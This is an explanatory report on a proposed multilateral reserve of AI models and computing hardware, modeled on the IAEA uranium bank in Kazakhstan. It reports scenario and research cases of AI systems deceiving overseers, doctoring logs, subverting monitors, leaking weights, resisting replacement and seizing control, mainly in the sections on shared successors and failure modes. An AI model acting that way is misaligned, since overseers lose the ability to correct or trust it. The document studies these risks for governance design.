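# A multilateral reserve of AI models and computing power, on the model of the nuclear fuel bank

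## What a shared successor AI is and why a reserve might be wanted

A multilateral AI reserve would be a stock of AI models, computing hardware or both that a third party holds on behalf of rival states and releases only if an AI system those states share has failed. It would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) low enriched uranium bank in Kazakhstan, which keeps reactor fuel for countries whose ordinary supply breaks down. No such reserve exists for AI. The case for one starts from a settlement in which two powers that have been racing to build the most capable AI stop, jointly design a single system, called the shared successor, and retire their own.

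### Weights, compute and misalignment

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called model weights. During training, a computer processes enormous quantities of data and adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model's output is good enough. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The original owner may never notice that it was copied.

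Training and running a model both take compute, meaning chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Unlike a model file, a data centre can't be copied. Compute is also very unevenly distributed. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, the Chinese share at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. A treaty about AI systems therefore deals with both model files, which a spy can carry off on a drive, and compute, which takes years of investment to build.

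A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its designers, or the people it serves, did not intend. Training shapes a model's aims, and engineers do not write them into the weights. Good behaviour in a test is weak proof of good aims, since a capable system may behave well only while it expects to be watched. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio treats loss of control as a separate category of risk. It typically happens when a system acquires a strong goal of preserving itself, and it puts the system in conflict with both its operator and the rest of society.

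### Why rivals would give up their own systems

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks the United States and China would face in racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. First, either country may be overtaken, since at most one can win. Second, the race may start a war, partly because AI capabilities are harder to assess than planes and missiles, which can be counted. Measurements of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong, so both governments may believe they would win a war, or both may fear that the balance of power is about to shift. Third, both countries may lose control of the systems they build, in which case it would hardly matter who came first. The paper recommends that the United States put safety work, alone and with others, ahead of winning. It does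 not propose a joint system, but these risks would make one attractive.

The simpler remedy is for everyone to stop developing superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement that would postpone it, potentially for decades. A halt has to hold even when each side suspects the other of cheating, and both sides give up any benefits the technology would have brought them. A shared successor might, in principle, address both problems.

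The idea is older than the present rivalry. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a short post to a mailing list, compared two AI systems that want to cooperate with two companies in the same position. Companies can trade, and pay for bargaining and for enforcing their contracts, or they can merge, and pay from then on for keeping managers in line with owners. AI systems, Dai suggested, have a cheaper way to merge. They build a third system and hand over all their information and assets to it. If U_A is a numerical score of how much the first system values each outcome, and U_B the same for the second, the new system maximises

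U = w · U_A + (1 − w) · U_B

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the two have bargained over. They need to check the new system only once, during construction, and Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. That seems right for a machine whose aims someone has written down in legible code. It is much less comforting for present models, whose aims lie somewhere in the weights, where nobody can yet read them off reliably. The whole arrangement leans on this one inspection.

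*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario of the coming years, includes a successor AI shared by the United States and China. In one of its two endings, the American system, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart have filled both countries with new weapons by 2029. The two AIs then propose to replace themselves with a "consensus" successor that they will design together, including its hardware, and whose goal will be for America, China and everyone else to flourish. Under international monitoring, the United States ceremoniously replaces Agent-5 with the new system, Consensus-1.

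The scenario also explains why such a deal could hold without goodwill. If one side defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs treaty-bound AI, as well as all of its adversary's. Either side can hide a data centre full of old models, but once most of the country runs on the successor, the successor is bound to hunt that data centre down. *AI 2027* states openly that all of this depends on someone first having learned how to align a superintelligence. In the story nobody has. Both parent systems are misaligned and strike a compromise between their own distorted aims. Consensus-1 inherits those aims, "has no rival", and kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

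The story is useful to a treaty drafter because it describes fairly exactly how a replacement would proceed and specifically where the weak point is. It is not evidence of how likely any of this is.

### Proposals for building AI jointly

Published plans for joint AI development do not go as far as a settlement between the two leading rivals, the United States and China. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues published a blueprint for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that would pool chips, researchers and data to build frontier models without either country. They propose this because, they argue, a state that relies on another country's AI risks data theft, degraded service or a complete cut-off, while a state that avoids such reliance falls behind. A power that had retired its own AI for a shared one would be dependent in much the same way, but its rival would be equally dependent.

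*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is closer in its mechanisms. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Forethought models the project on the satellite consortium Intelsat. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and half of the project's data centres, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. To prevent the United States from taking over, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and distribute the parts among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes the United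 States would not accept it as one.

The note describes itself as a work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its specifics. Even so, its plan has a significant gap, because it includes ways to stop the joint system but no provision for what its members would run in its place.

### What failure would leave

If both powers retire their own systems, a failure of the shared successor would leave neither with anything comparable. Rebuilding would take time and money. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites about four months as the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre and twelve months as the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 the leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion and the leading training run $6.6 billion. Those figures are for a working economy, but after a failure,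 the grid operators, hospitals and armies that had come to depend on the successor would be trying to manage without it.

A government that foresees this has good reason not to sign, or to sign and hide something. Finke's analysis of a simpler agreement, a cap on the computing power that anyone may use in training, supports this concern. Governments' views of AI are likely to change quickly, so they will probably prefer a treaty they could plausibly leave, and they are more likely to violate one that leaves them too little freedom. The arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey mostly address this with rules for withdrawal. A state that withdraws from a cap on training can resume training, but withdrawing from a shared successor achieves much less because the state has no system to go back to.

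A reserve might ease this problem. It would assure each power that a failure would not leave it with nothing, and unlike a secret copy, it would be open to inspection by the other power. Whether each power would do better to keep its own declared backup is discussed later.

### Which failures a reserve could help with

The mildest failure is an outage, in which the successor is sound but unavailable, perhaps because an attack has cut power to its data centres. People then need spare hardware and a copy of the successor to run on it. A worse failure is corruption, in which a faulty update or sabotage alters the weights. The remedy is a clean copy from before the change, provided that somebody kept one and can tell when the change occurred. People would not necessarily want the old national systems back in either case.

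A reserve might change what people decide if they discover that the successor is misaligned while they can still switch it off, because turning off a suspect system is disruptive when everything runs on it. The reserve would need a system of another origin, since a copy of the successor would have the same aims. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shows how this could go. American officials suspect their most capable model, Agent-4, and set it and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other for a week. Agent-4 has doctored its own logs, and the results look ambiguous to the human scientists. The White House judges Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned and orders every running copy shut down. It is willing to do this because it can carry on with Elara-3. In the scenario, the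 United States and China lose less by cutting themselves off from Agent-4 because they have a viable alternative, while dozens of governments without one are open to its offers.

But the shutdown in that story is incomplete. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal its weights, and it later plants more copies in crypto-mining farms and regional data centres around the world. A reserve can restore what people lose when they turn a system off, but it cannot retrieve copies that have escaped.

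A reserve is useless against an AI system that already controls events. In *AI 2027*, the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their future is December 2027, more than a year before the two powers adopt Consensus-1. By mid-2028, officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations, and it has completely subverted the system that monitors it. A reserve of old models would have changed nothing in 2029, because the people guarding it would have been taking advice from the systems they were guarding against, and the stored models would have been misaligned too. Nor would anyone have thought of using the reserve, since the alignment problem appears solved to most people in the story. This is the most troubling weakness of the idea, because people who have already lost control may mistake their situation for success.

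The rest of this report therefore assumes that people can still switch the shared successor off and that enough of them know something is wrong. If either assumption is false, no clause on custody or release has any effect, and the only effective safeguard is the decision whether to adopt the successor.

### A running example

Suppose two powers, A and B, have designed a shared successor AI and agreed to retire their existing systems. When they began to negotiate, A's best systems were some months ahead of B's, similar to the roughly seven-month lead over China that Finke assumes for the United States. Before retiring its systems, each power becomes a depositor by contributing models or hardware to a reserve. The reserve is in a host state, H, which took no part in the AI race. A custodian, an international body with its own staff, controls the site and carries out or refuses any release.

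The custodian cannot open the reserve alone. Seven key holders, who may be people or institutions, each hold part of the technical means to unlock it, and an agreed number of them must consent. The release rule sets the conditions and procedure for opening the reserve. Seizure means taking, copying or gaining control of the reserve in any other way, whether H's soldiers do it by surrounding the building or A's intelligence service does it over a network.

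The treaty has to name the reserve as an exception, because a successor bound to find and expose hidden stores of old AI would otherwise treat it as a violation. But the exception also reveals the reserve's existence to the successor, whether or not the successor is aligned.

Suppose that in the third year B's engineers report signs that the successor is misleading its overseers, and B asks for a release from the reserve. A's engineers see only a minor fault in the same evidence, and A suspects that B mainly wants its old models back. The custodian has a few days to act, and H's government has begun to consider how valuable the reserve's contents would be to it. A competent draft specifies in advance how such a dispute is handled.

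### What others have proposed

No one appears to have published a proposal for a multilateral AI reserve of this kind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The ideas it reports include inspection agencies, chip controls, mutual deterrence and benefit sharing, but not a sealed backup for a system that rivals share.

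A similar arrangement exists in commerce on a smaller scale. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* advertises a service in which a neutral agent keeps a supplier's model weights, training data and settings, and releases them to the customer if the supplier fails or drops the product. Such a contract works because a court can enforce it, but no court could make A or B comply.

Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* recommends setting up several non-profit laboratories in different countries as a "plan B" against rogue AI, so that the defence has no single point of failure. The laboratories would work continuously and hold nothing in reserve for an emergency.

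The closest proposal to such a reserve is the "Frontier AI Collaborative" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an international partnership that would acquire or develop advanced AI and give countries access to it. The paper mentions the fuel bank as one model for the Collaborative. It also warns that the most useful models are general-purpose, easy to copy and dangerous in the wrong hands, a difficulty that any reserve would share. However, the Collaborative is meant for routine use by societies that the market serves badly, whereas the fuel bank's uranium in Kazakhstan is meant for use when a supply fails.

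## How the IAEA fuel bank works and where the comparison with AI breaks down

The fuel bank deals with a narrow problem in the spread of nuclear weapons. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a reactor going, and most power reactors need between 2 and 5 per cent. Raising that share is called enrichment, and the product at this level is low enriched uranium, or LEU. The same kind of plant can also enrich uranium enough for a bomb. A country that fears losing its foreign fuel supply therefore has a respectable reason to build a plant that also gives it the option of a weapon. Iran had grounds for that fear after its 1979 revolution, when the United States stopped supplying fuel for its research reactor and France did not deliver uranium that Iran believed it was owed. A stock of fuel held outside the country's control, but open to any country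 in good standing, would weaken the case for a national plant.

### How the bank came about

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called for international assurances of fuel supply. President Eisenhower had proposed half a century earlier that such an agency keep a bank of nuclear material. About a dozen proposals followed ElBaradei's call. The fuel bank grew out of one from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, which offered the IAEA $50 million of Warren Buffett's money in September 2006. Holgate, an NTI vice president, told an IAEA meeting that within two years the IAEA had to approve a reserve and its member states had to add $100 million in money or uranium. NTI left all other decisions to the IAEA and its members, including where to keep the stock and who would decide on requests for fuel.

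Donors pledged money for the bank before the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved it. By May 2009 the United States had promised about $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each and Norway $5 million. But the Board could not agree. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011), a pair of studies from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, records that NTI extended its deadline three times. The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010, when only Kazakhstan had offered to host it.

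Negotiating the host agreement then took nearly three and a half years. Rauf (2015) blames inexperience on both sides and the IAEA's demands. The parties signed it in August 2015, and the first uranium, 32 cylinders from the French company Orano, reached the site on 17 October 2019. Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, delivered the remaining 28 that December.

The IAEA fuel bank took thirteen years to go from offer to full stock, even though donors had promised the money in advance. A and B would be negotiating something much more contentious. If they began retiring their own systems during the talks on a reserve, they could easily spend years without a backup, so a treaty should require a working reserve before either of them retires any system.

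The stock is 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to up to 4.95 per cent and stored as a solid in sixty steel cylinders of about 1.5 tonnes each. (Rauf's figure of 62 kilograms per cylinder cannot be right, since sixty of those would hold less than four tonnes.) The stock is enough for the first full load of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, or for refuelling one three times. Holgate had advised against storing finished fuel rods, because reactors differ and nobody could know whose would need them. Uranium hexafluoride can be made into fuel for different reactors, but a country drawing on the bank still has to find a factory to do this.

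### Making a withdrawal

Suppose a country with one nuclear power plant loses its supplier in a political quarrel. The IAEA will sell it uranium from the bank if it meets five criteria:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to the plant.
- The country cannot get LEU on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest report on safeguards, its system of inspection and accounting, found that the country had not diverted declared nuclear material.
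- The Board has no safeguards issue concerning that country under consideration.
- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection and will cover the uranium it receives.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether the request qualifies and keeps the Board informed, but the Board does not vote. Khlopkov, whose study of a similar Russian reserve is in the volume Yudin edited, explains such a rule by noting that the Board may include the states that cut off the supply, and they might try to block the release as well. Under the fourth criterion, an open safeguards question is enough to stop a sale, so governments on the Board might still block a request by keeping a question open, though no occasion to try this has arisen yet.

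The country then signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking. Holgate had suggested charging the price in the broken contract, so that nobody would stage a dispute to get cheaper fuel. Charging the restocking cost keeps the bank from losing money, but the buyer must pay the market price even during a crisis, so the bank insures a country only against being refused fuel.

After payment, the cylinders of uranium go by train to a plant that can make fuel from it. The country may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor and, under the model agreement that Rauf describes, only for the power plant that lost its supply. The country may not use the uranium for any military purpose, and it needs the IAEA's agreement to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on. The IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any country's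 export controls.

### The agreement with Kazakhstan

The IAEA's host agreement with Kazakhstan (French text: *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement*, 2017) leaves the uranium in the IAEA's legal possession and under its control. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition, confiscate, expropriate or otherwise interfere with the uranium, whether through its executive, courts or legislature.

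Nobody may enter the bank without the Director General's consent, with three exceptions. Kazakh regulators may carry out the inspections the law requires of them, the site operator may do its contracted work, and Kazakhstan may act immediately if an emergency occurs or threatens. Kazakhstan must ensure that the operator logs every such entry and reports it promptly. The IAEA may also fit its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment.

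Kazakhstan has much more practical control over the bank than the legal language suggests. The uranium is stored inside a working factory, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The plant has prime responsibility for safety and security, and Kazakhstan provides the police at the perimeter. If a future government wanted to take the uranium, the IAEA would have a very strong legal claim to it, but Kazakhstan's armed guards would control access. The arrangement has worked well in friendly conditions. Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that a team of three IAEA staff and three outside experts visited in September 2025, concluded that the plant had taken all necessary measures, and recommended some improvements. But a safety review cannot test whether a host country would keep its agreement if it had a strong reason to break it.

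Kazakhstan charges the IAEA one euro a year. It pays for electricity, heating and the staff it provides, while the IAEA pays for the uranium, its transport and its own monitoring. If a breach by Kazakhstan ends the agreement, Kazakhstan must pay to move the bank abroad. The penalty is modest, but it means that a host that breaks the agreement cannot leave the custodian to pay for the move.

The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) sets out how disputes are settled. If talks fail, three arbitrators make a final decision. Each side picks one, and those two pick the third, who presides. If one side has not chosen within six months of the other, or if the two arbitrators cannot agree on a third within another six months, the President of the International Court of Justice fills the place on request. An uncooperative party can therefore delay the hearing by about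 a year. That delay hardly matters for a store of uranium, but in the running example the custodian has a few days to act on B's request, so arbitration of this kind could only settle afterwards who had been right and what they were owed.

The agreement entered into force on 31 January 2017 for ten years. It renews automatically for another ten unless either party gives notice at least a year before the term ends. Neither party appears to have done so by the first deadline, at the end of January 2026. Notice would have gone through diplomatic channels and might not have been reported, but other signs point towards renewal. In December 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, praised the bank's successful operation in a meeting with Kazakhstan's foreign minister, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and the IAEA Reaffirm Commitment to Further Strengthening Multifaceted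 Cooperation* (2025). Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) still described the country as the bank's host four months after the deadline. The two sides have also signed a plan for nuclear cooperation until 2036, though the account in Nuclear Engineering International's *Kazakhstan strengthens ties with IAEA* does not mention the bank.

A year's notice gives the IAEA time to find another site for sixty cylinders. The same notice would leave little margin for a reserve that includes computing hardware, since Finke puts the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre at about a year too.

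### Suppliers' consent and the route out

A state that exports nuclear material often attaches conditions that stay with it, such as requiring the exporter's consent before the buyer passes it on. These conditions, known in the trade as flags, could stop a fuel bank from working, because a government that had cut off a customer might also be able to veto that customer's emergency supply.

ElBaradei said in 2009 that the IAEA would buy only uranium that came without conditions conflicting with the bank's purpose. Some supplier states later argued that the IAEA should still obtain their consent before it supplied anyone. The IAEA's staff refused and pointed to Russia, which had already given the agency authority to pass on uranium from the reserve Russia keeps in Siberia. Rauf, writing before the IAEA had bought any uranium, agreed with the staff. But the model supply agreement Rauf describes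 makes the uranium subject to the IAEA's obligations to the states where it was mined or processed, which seems to leave suppliers a way to impose conditions.

The same dispute would arise over an AI reserve. A might deposit its best models on condition that nobody runs them without its approval. That condition would sound like reasonable caution about dangerous technology, but it would let A block B from using the models in an emergency.

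Uranium leaving the bank must also cross other countries, because Kazakhstan is landlocked. The rail route to the seaport of St Petersburg is several thousand kilometres long. In June 2015 the IAEA signed a transit agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, which must ensure safe and timely passage and may not tax or interfere with the cargo. The Board approved this agreement alongside the one with Kazakhstan, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*. The IAEA later signed a transit agreement with China too. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that the first shipment to the bank went by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and then by train, and took more than four weeks.

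Russia and China both sell enriched uranium commercially, so a customer might turn to the bank because one of them had refused to supply it. A country at odds with Russia would have to rely on a Russian promise, or on China, to deliver its emergency fuel. Model weights don't need to travel by rail, but if users had to reach a reserve of computing power over a network, the states that controlled the cables would have similar power over it.

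### The record so far

No country is known to have used the bank. The Ulba plant confirmed that nobody had asked for fuel since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*.

The bank's lack of use is hard to interpret. A reserve of last resort should go unused most of the time, and its existence may have reassured somebody. But the danger may equally have been small to begin with. Rauf notes that the world's enrichment capacity exceeded demand in 2015 and that the market delivered more than 380 reactor reloads a year, compared with the three in the bank. Either way, the IAEA has shown since 2019 that an international body can keep a stock safely in a cooperative country, but not that the release procedure works when a powerful state objects.

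Other governments have set up similar assurances. Russia's reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, full since late 2010, holds 120 tonnes of uranium, enough for the first loads of two 1,000-megawatt reactors. Russia pays to keep the uranium there, and the Director General can order a release without asking the Board or Moscow. The Russian government has committed in advance to issuing the export licences. However, either party can end the arrangement with a year's notice, and the uranium remains Russian property on Russian soil until it is released. Khlopkov credits the project's speed partly to Russia's willingness to pay for everything and partly to the fact that it already had the plant. Preparing the storage building cost only about $1 million.

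Under the Nuclear Fuel Assurance of 2011, the British government promises not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. The United States has kept its own fuel stock, the American Assured Fuel Supply, since 2011. A country that loses its fuel supply can therefore turn to several guarantors with different politics, a choice that a single AI reserve could not offer.

Many developing countries disliked these schemes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and they saw the schemes as an attempt to take away part of that right and leave a cartel of suppliers in charge. The Board approved the Russian reserve in November 2009 by 23 votes to 8, with 3 abstentions. Russia had also planned a shared enrichment company, the International Uranium Enrichment Center, and a draft of its founding agreement admitted only organisations from countries without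 their own enrichment plants. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine were among the states that told the IAEA they would not give up the right to enrich. Russia dropped the condition shortly before the agreement was signed.

The IAEA bank makes no such demand either. IAEA members accepted it on the understanding that it would not limit their choices about fuel. That understanding probably made the bank possible, but it also makes the bank's effect on proliferation very hard to measure. The IAEA's overview names no country that has given up enrichment because of the bank. Khlopkov observes that most newcomers to nuclear power have neither the technology nor the economic need for an enrichment plant, so a country that decides against one may do so because of the price rather than because of the bank.

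The fuel bank is an awkward precedent for A and B. States accepted it because they did not have to give up anything, but an AI reserve would exist only because two powers had already made large concessions.

### Where the comparison breaks down

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares data centres with enrichment plants because both need heavy investment, both have outputs that can be used safely or harmfully, and the quality of each can be measured, in operations per watt or level of enrichment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up the comparison that Ho and colleagues drew with the fuel bank. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three common objections to using the IAEA as a model: that states do not agree on the risks of frontier AI, that AI is intangible software while nuclear material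 is physical, and that the IAEA has failed. The paper disputes the first and the last. The objection about software is the serious one for a reserve, and it applies much more to stored models than to stored chips.

**Unlike uranium, models can be copied.** When the IAEA sells a cylinder of uranium, its stock shrinks and the buyer pays to replace it. A custodian that releases a model still has it. This is partly an advantage, since the reserve never runs down, two recipients can each receive a copy, and the custodian can keep duplicates in several places.

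Security is a much larger problem for an AI reserve because model weights can be copied. The fuel bank's host agreement lets people enter the Kazakh store without the Director General's consent in three cases. This does little harm because nobody can slip out with a 1.5-tonne cylinder, and an inspector would notice if one were missing. In a store of model weights, one contractor's visit or one false fire alarm might be long enough to copy everything, and nothing would be missing afterwards. Whoever adapts the agreement for AI should start by rewriting the clause that allows these entries.

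Copying also undermines the limits on use. IAEA inspectors can account for uranium after it has left the bank, and a reactor eventually consumes it. If the custodian released a model to B for the length of an emergency, B could keep a copy afterward, and a promise to delete it would be nearly impossible to check. Chips are more like uranium, because each can do only so much work at a time and the custodian can see that it has gone. But chips, unlike spent fuel, would still be usable after the emergency, so a treaty would have to provide for their return.

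**The fuel bank is sized to help one country that has fallen out with its supplier while the rest of the market still works.** Holgate put the minimum credible stock at one reactor's first load, and the IAEA bought roughly that much. The stock is enough for three reloads, which is less than one per cent of what the market delivers in a year. When a shared successor fails, A and B lose it on the same day, along with everyone else who depended on it. An AI reserve on the fuel bank's scale might keep some power grids and hospitals running, and the parties would have to agree beforehand whose.

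The rest of the procedure also depends on other systems still working. The country short of fuel can pay for restocking because uranium is still for sale. Banks can transfer the money, trains run, and the Director General's staff can read their email. If all of these had come to rely on the successor, the failure that made the reserve necessary could also prevent the custodian from delivering it. The fuel bank's designers had little reason to worry about this kind of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup. They also had little reason to make delivery fast. A power plant refuels at long intervals, so its owner can usually foresee a shortage and wait four weeks for a train, but a hospital whose systems have just stopped cannot wait that long.

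It is also fairly easy to confirm that a plant has no fuel on order. But A's and B's engineers disagree about whether the successor is misleading its overseers, and none of the IAEA's five criteria would help settle that question.

Low-enriched uranium does not deteriorate in storage, and the main upkeep is recertifying the cylinders for transport. An AI reserve left untouched would lose value every year, even if the model files remain intact, because the hardware, software and threats around them change.

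**Anyone who seized the fuel-grade uranium in Kazakhstan would need an enrichment plant to make a bomb from it.** Kazakhstan is not among the countries that Rauf lists as having one, and Kazatomprom's share of the stock was enriched at a Russian plant. Kazakhstan could therefore sell the uranium but could not readily turn it into a weapon. A capable AI model, by contrast, can be run without further processing, on the same day, by anyone who has the weights and enough computing power. A host without large data centres would be a little like Kazakhstan, although it could still sell a copy of the model to someone who had them.

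**Uranium is easier to verify than an AI model.** The IAEA's experts checked the cylinders on arrival, and the agreement provides for weighing and sampling them, so it doesn't matter to the customer whether a cylinder came from Orano or Kazatomprom. It would matter a great deal to B whether a stored model came from A, because A could have trained hidden loyalties into it and no reliable test yet exists that would rule them out. A custodian can certify that the file is the one A handed over, but not that the model is safe for B to use.

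**The bank's customers are not great powers.** A state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement to buy from the bank. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers have no such agreement, because they choose which of their facilities to open to inspection. The IAEA is therefore always dealing with a state that is weaker than some others, and its final sanction is to report that state to the Security Council. An AI reserve would instead serve the two strongest parties in the system. If these were the United States and China, each could veto any Council action over its own breach.

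## Deciding what to store and keeping it usable

The IAEA had little to decide about the contents of its fuel bank, because most power reactors run on low enriched uranium. A and B have a harder choice, because they could deposit finished models, hardware to run models on, or what is needed to train new ones. These options differ in how soon they would help after a failure, how much each power could trust them, and how long they would stay useful.

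### A small file and a large machine

Suppose A's last model has two trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and each takes up two bytes. The whole model then occupies

2,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 4 terabytes

which fits on a few drives. To run the model, operators have to load all of it into the memory of specialised chips. With 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, one running copy needs

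4,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 20.8

or at least 21 chips, and in practice more, because the chips also need memory for the work in progress. Say 32. If one copy could serve 500 people at once, and half a million people in a country needed it at the busiest moment, the country would need 1,000 copies and 32,000 chips. The numbers of users are guesses, and different ones could easily change the answer tenfold, but serving a whole country would still take data centres and a great deal of electricity.

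*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that outsiders can detect a cluster of that size, measure its capacity and block access to it. A custodian that held only drives would have the models, which are easy to steal, without the computing power needed to make them useful.

The AI company Anthropic already stores its old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house for at least as long as the company exists, and called this a small, low-cost step. Anthropic still retires old models because keeping them available to users is much more expensive, with cost and complexity rising roughly in line with the number of models. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but left open to paying subscribers,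 according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It did not promise to do the same for other models. A and B would need something closer to this continued access than to storage alone, from a custodian that could outlast any company.

Anthropic also had a safety reason for its promise. In fictional test scenarios, some of its models behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. A's and B's retiring systems might cooperate more readily if they expected to be stored instead of deleted, though nobody has tested this.

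### Candidates for deposit

The obvious deposit is each power's last separate model. It is the power's most capable system, its engineers know it well, and the power's other software already works with it. If B's engineers came to suspect the successor, they would want their old model back. But it is also the model people have had the least time to test, and A has no reason to trust B's. Both models would probably have helped build the successor, so they may share its faults. They would also be the most valuable items in the building for a thief to steal.

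A and B could instead deposit an older, weaker model that both have examined. Thousands of people may have spent years trying to make it misbehave, and neither power would have to rely on the other's account of the results. They could use an openly published model, which a thief would gain nothing by stealing. But the older model may not be able to do the work. A hospital that has let the successor plan treatments for three years can't hand the job to a much weaker system and carry on as before.

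Narrow tools are programs that do one job, such as balancing a power grid or scheduling operating theatres. They are the easiest deposit to check, because engineers can compare each tool's output with what the job requires. Some specialised systems also perform impressively on far less compute than the leading general models use. However, somebody has to decide in advance which services should get a tool and then keep each tool fitted to the equipment it controls. A grid program also would not help engineers work out what had gone wrong with the successor.

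A treaty should not provide for compute alone. A reserve that held only hardware would contain no model to copy, but it would be useless to a state that had honestly deleted its old systems and had no model to run. It would also provide a data centre to any state that had hidden a copy of its old systems.

Training data and code would let engineers build a new model after a failure and correct any mistake they had found. People can read code and examine samples of the data, but they can't inspect weights this way. However, training takes months, would cost billions of dollars, and would not recreate the old model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that training does not give identical results each time, so tests of the original could not be relied on for its replacement.

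The table below compares these deposits, and clean copies of the successor itself, against the failures described earlier. The times are rough estimates that assume working hardware is already on site.

| Deposit | If the successor is unavailable or corrupted | If the successor is misaligned | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy of the successor | Full replacement | No help | Hours |
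| Last separate models | Good replacement | Helps only if they do not share the fault | Hours to days |
| Older model that both have examined | Partial replacement | Probably helps with simpler work | Hours to days |
| Narrow tools | Cover the chosen services | Cover the chosen services | Minutes to hours |
| Compute alone | Helps if a copy of the successor survives | Helps only whoever kept a model | Depends on the model |
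| Training data and code | Too slow for the emergency | Help with rebuilding | Months |

The most defensible reserve would hold narrow tools, an older model that both powers have examined, clean copies of the successor for ordinary outages, and enough hardware to run them. The last separate models would add the most ability and the most danger. A treaty could leave them out or allow their release only at a late stage.

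### Faults that a backup may share

A common-cause failure can reach a backup AI system through shared data, methods or ancestry. Two models share ancestry if engineers built one from the other or trained it on the other's output. A successor that A's and B's old systems helped design would probably share all three with them.

Models from different makers tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined cases where two models both answered a question wrongly, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. The models agreed 60 per cent of the time on average. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more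 often. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for maker and, where known, architecture and size.

Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three rival American companies, on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

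A and B therefore can't assume that two models are independent just because different countries built them. These studies cover wrong answers, though, and their findings may not apply to models' aims. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the answer keys, since good models would tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

More direct evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and a version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists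 and ask it for its favourite animal. The student sometimes picks cats, although the lists never mention them.

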